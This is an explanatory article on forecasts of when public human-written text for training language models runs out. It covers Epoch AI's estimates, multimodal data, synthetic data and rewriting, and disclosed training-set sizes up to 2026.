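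O'Brien wrote that a shortage of new public text would pressure companies to use emails and text messages. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that companies would do so at scale. People wrote their messages without expecting anyone to train a model on them, so using them would be a grave violation of privacy and would probably lead to legal challenges. A model might also reveal personal information from its training text to other users. They expected social media posts to be of substantially lower quality than web pages, and had little evidence about the quality of messages. Competing companies each hold part of the text, so no single developer is likely to have all of it for one training run. Without private text, a developer following the 2024 demand curve would run out of unfiltered text in about 2029, only a year after the median date for filtered text.

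## Later forecasts and the record up to December 2026

The June 2024 revision counted only text. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of the largest training run feasible by the end of the decade, added images, video and sound. It starts from much the same stock of text, about 30 times the size of the largest training sets then known. Under the Chinchilla rule, training on 30 times as much text takes 900 times the computation, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Computation was growing fourfold a year, so developers would reach that level in about five years, in 2029, the same year that the June figures give for unfiltered indexed text.

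### Counting pictures as text

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Adding these to a stock of text means converting them into tokens, as models that handle images do, but the number of tokens per image varies widely. Chameleon-34B uses 1,024, while the most efficient encoders use 32. Epoch AI adjusted the 32 to 22 to allow for the size of a typical text vocabulary, and applied that rate to each image and each second of video. The visual stock is therefore about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. Recorded sound adds another 50 to 100 trillion.

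The result depends heavily on how images and video are converted into tokens. At Chameleon's rate of 1,024 tokens per image, the same images and videos would count as about 20,000 trillion tokens, 40 times the text, without containing any more information. According to the study's summary, images, video and sound could plausibly triple the stock of data, which would allow about nine times as much computation. On the study's central estimates, images and video less than double the stock, which allows about 3.5 times as much computation.

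After allowing for filtering, repetition and the uncertain exchange rate, Epoch AI estimated that the data available by 2030 would be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. (Another passage gives 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion, which fits the published limits on computation, 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, slightly better.) Epoch AI illustrated the top of the range with generous values at every step. It assumed that a stock of 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video would double by 2030, and that developers would discard 80% of it and train on the rest ten times.

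Epoch AI expected electric power to limit training before data did, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. But a compute-optimal run of that size would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of available data, so a data shortage by 2030 remained possible.

### Paying for data with computation

The August 2024 estimate left out synthetic data, because Epoch AI considered the evidence mixed. The study did work out what such data might cost. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, and already has a generator that took a tenth as much computation to train. Under the Chinchilla rule, the generator has N/√10 parameters. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, since the generator learns nothing from it. Epoch AI had found earlier that letting a model reason step by step costs about ten times as much, and improves its answers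 as much as ten times the training computation would. So text good enough for the new model costs about

10 × 2 × (N/√10) × D ≈ 6.3ND

which is close to the 6ND that training on it costs. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the bill. With computation growing fourfold a year, that amounts to a delay of six months.

This technique works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a developer can run versions of a program against its tests and keep only those that pass. Where the check is unreliable, extra computation brings less and less improvement. Another danger is model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn too much from the output of other models. Epoch AI called its calculation very speculative because nobody had yet shown the technique working at scale in the main phase of training a leading model.

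By September 2025, synthetic data had become one of the main reasons to expect continued growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concluded that data would not run out by 2030, "although human-generated text might". It put public human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, the same range as for the effective stock in 2024. On current trends, the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, and sooner if developers overtrain.

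The other main reason was again images, video and audio, which might expand the stock tenfold or more. They only help if training on them improves the abilities people value as much as training on more text would. Epoch AI noted that models were still weaker at answering questions about images than at handling text.

Reasoning training was the biggest change since 2024. In this later phase of training, a developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, has it write out many attempts, and reinforces the ones that succeed. A few problems can produce a lot of text because the attempts can be very long. Epoch AI cited an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written material for the reasoning training of its R1 model, and that the model generated trillions of tokens from them, on the order of 100,000 for every human-written one. Developers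 can therefore keep increasing training computation with little additional human text.

Epoch AI was unsure how far this would extend beyond mathematics and programming. A language model by itself can only write what its training has made likely, and some important abilities may lie outside that. The forecast also concerns whether computation can keep growing, not when training sets will match the stock of text, and it gives no new date for low-quality text.

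Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised the forecast in 2026. Its *AI scaling* page lists studies of chips, data centres and spending from April to November 2026, but none of the stock of data. No titles in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, mention the subject from May to August either. Stanford's AI Index still repeats the 2024 forecast's range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

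### How large training sets became

The 2022 historical projection implies that the largest training set in April 2025 would contain about 7.5 trillion words. That month, Alibaba released Qwen3, which Epoch AI lists as trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is about 29 trillion words, nearly four times the projection. Even the fastest growth in the 2022 interval would have produced only 13 trillion. The central projection does not reach the size of Qwen3's training set until late 2027.

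Since then, no developer has disclosed a larger training dataset. DeepSeek trained both models in its V4 series on more than 32 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a technical summary of the larger model, gives a figure of 33 trillion for it. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates the release to 23 April 2026. Two months earlier, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) described a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion.

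| Model | Released | Training set (trillion tokens) | In words (trillion) | 2022 projection (trillion words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | 24 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 29 | 7.5 |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 | 14 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 32 | 26 | 12.6 |

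(The figure for Llama 4 may include images, since Meta trained it on more than text.)

Overtraining explains much of the overshoot. Qwen3 took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, only about twice as much computation as PaLM in 2022. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much computation called for about 4 trillion tokens, but Alibaba used nine times as many. A projection based on computation alone would not have accounted for the difference.

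Synthetic text could account for some of the overshoot too, but probably not all of it. Three-quarters of Qwen3's tokens would have to be synthetic for its human-written text to match the projection. In the best-documented case, Trinity Large, the share was about 40%. If Qwen3's share was similar, it was still trained on about 17 trillion words of human-written text, more than twice the projection.

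The 2022 paper also estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words, and expected training sets to reach this size in early or mid-2024. The date was about right, since Llama 3 passed that size in April 2024. But developers did not run short of good text. The largest disclosed training set more than doubled over the following year, because filtering had improved and carefully filtered web pages turned out to serve as well as books and papers. Any estimate of the stock of good text therefore depends partly on how well developers can filter.

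The record for the largest disclosed training set has stood since April 2025, and the reason is unclear. Good text may be getting scarce, or developers may be putting new computation into reasoning training. But larger undisclosed sets may well exist, since many developers of leading models no longer publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI's table has no figure for any Anthropic model, or for any Google model after PaLM 2 in 2023.

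### The doubtful 150 trillion

Epoch AI's table lists a training set of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is four times the size of Qwen3's and would change the account above, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the size only as "trillions of tokens". The card does give the number of active parameters, 5.13 billion, and the length of the training run, 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips.

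Epoch AI probably worked backwards from chip-hours to the token count it lists for gpt-oss-120b. *Estimation*, the guide to its database, explains how to calculate training computation from chip-hours and uses the same 6ND rule as the forecasts. The table lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model. Dividing that by six times its 5.13 × 10⁹ active parameters gives 159 trillion tokens, close to the listed figure.

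The result depends on assumptions about the chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and large training runs usually achieve 30% to 50% of the maximum. The model card gives neither the number format for this phase of training nor the percentage achieved, so the same chip-hours could correspond to between 74 trillion and 250 trillion tokens.

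All of these figures count every token the model processed, including repeats. Dataset size should exclude repeats, as Our World in Data (2026) notes. OpenAI's model card describes one dataset for both gpt-oss models, but Epoch AI lists only 23 trillion tokens for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. If both estimates are right and both models were trained on the whole dataset, the larger model went through it six or seven times. It would then have been trained on less distinct text than Qwen3. The 150 trillion figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone has trained on a third of the indexed web.

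### Two growth rates

Epoch AI states alongside its table that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, while *AI in 2030* gives 2.7. The rates probably differ because they cover different models. *AI in 2030* measures frontier models, the most advanced of their time. The table covers language models of every size since 2010, and until 2020 many researchers trained small models on standard collections of one or two million words. Those models later disappear from the table, which raises the average even if the largest training sets do not grow.

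The table also mixes units, which slightly exaggerates growth. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, but the table lists 580 billion, apparently in words. The Qwen3 entry is in tokens.

The choice of starting point matters more. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Qwen3 in April 2025, dataset size grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. But Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, already had a slightly larger training set than GPT-3. Measured from GNMT, dataset size grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year, the rate that the 2022 forecast assumed.

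These rates differ enough to determine whether the 2022 range holds. The following dates assume that the largest training set in December 2026 is still 36 trillion tokens, and that the raw indexed web grows by 5% a year from 510 trillion tokens in mid-2024. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, they match the indexed web in late 2029. If they grow by a factor of 1.7, they match it in autumn 2032, a few months after the historical median published in 2022.

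### Rewriting good pages instead of reading bad ones

Developers have so far mostly kept filtering out low-quality text instead of moving on to it, as the 2022 forecast assumed they would. FineWeb, a large open training set made from Common Crawl, leaves out about 85% of the tokens its makers started with, according to the August 2024 study. Some developers have also found a way to get more out of the pages they keep.

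DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text when it prepared the training data for Trinity Large. About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting web pages, 1 trillion from similar work in other languages and 800 billion from rewriting computer code. A model turned pages into questions and answers, gave them the tone of a textbook, or reorganised them to pack in more information. DatologyAI started with high-quality pages, so this process did not use the low-quality part of the web.

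The order of training also favoured good text. The 20-trillion-token mix had three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. In each successive phase, DatologyAI replaced general web text with more code, mathematics and science, and chose better examples within each category. Text of middling quality was therefore used mostly early in training.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* attributes the model's test results to data preparation as a whole. It doesn't compare the rewritten pages with the same number of fresh ones, or with the discarded pages, so it can't show whether rewritten pages are more useful than either. It does show that a developer with a large budget preferred rewriting pages to lowering its quality standards.

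Rewriting also weakens the link between dataset size and the stock of human text. All the tokens in a rewritten page count as new, although its facts come from a page the developer already had. If all the synthetic text went into Trinity Large's mix, at most 12 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens came from people. A developer could enlarge its training sets this way for years without the amount of human text in them approaching the size of the human web.

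The best argument for eventually using low-quality text is that rewriting good pages cannot supply information they leave out. A badly written forum post may contain the only public account of how to repair a particular machine. Mohri and colleagues' results also suggest that raw text will eventually be the better choice, but only from about 10³⁰ FLOP, five times the computation that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Until then, the experiments favour filtering, which is also what developers do.

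### Text that leaves the web, and text that machines add

Owners can remove text from the usable stock by going to court or by blocking the crawlers that collect it. In August 2024, Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume. Many people who write on public sites keep the rights to their words, but would struggle to prove that a developer had trained on them or to pay for a lawsuit. Large publishers can sue, or they can sell access to their text. OpenAI had by then reached agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media.

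The losses would fall mainly on books and established news outlets, which are among the best sources, so restrictions threaten the high-quality stock more than the low-quality stock. They would have to be very extensive to change the date when all text runs out. On the 2024 figures, losing half of the indexed web would bring that date forward by ten months, and losing nine-tenths would bring it forward by less than three years.

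Language models can produce more text than the web gains. *AI in 2030* put OpenAI's output in early 2024 at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI's earlier study projected that the indexed web would grow by half between 2024 and 2030, or by roughly 40 trillion tokens a year. OpenAI's models alone were thus already producing nearly as much text as the indexed web was expected to add. Much of this output stays in private conversations, but if even a quarter of it were published online, it would make up over a fifth of the expected growth.

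Leaving machine-written pages out of the stock makes little difference to the date. If people had stopped adding to the web in mid-2024, training sets would match the stock of human text only about three months sooner. If a tenth of the human pages also vanished each year, they would match it nine months sooner.
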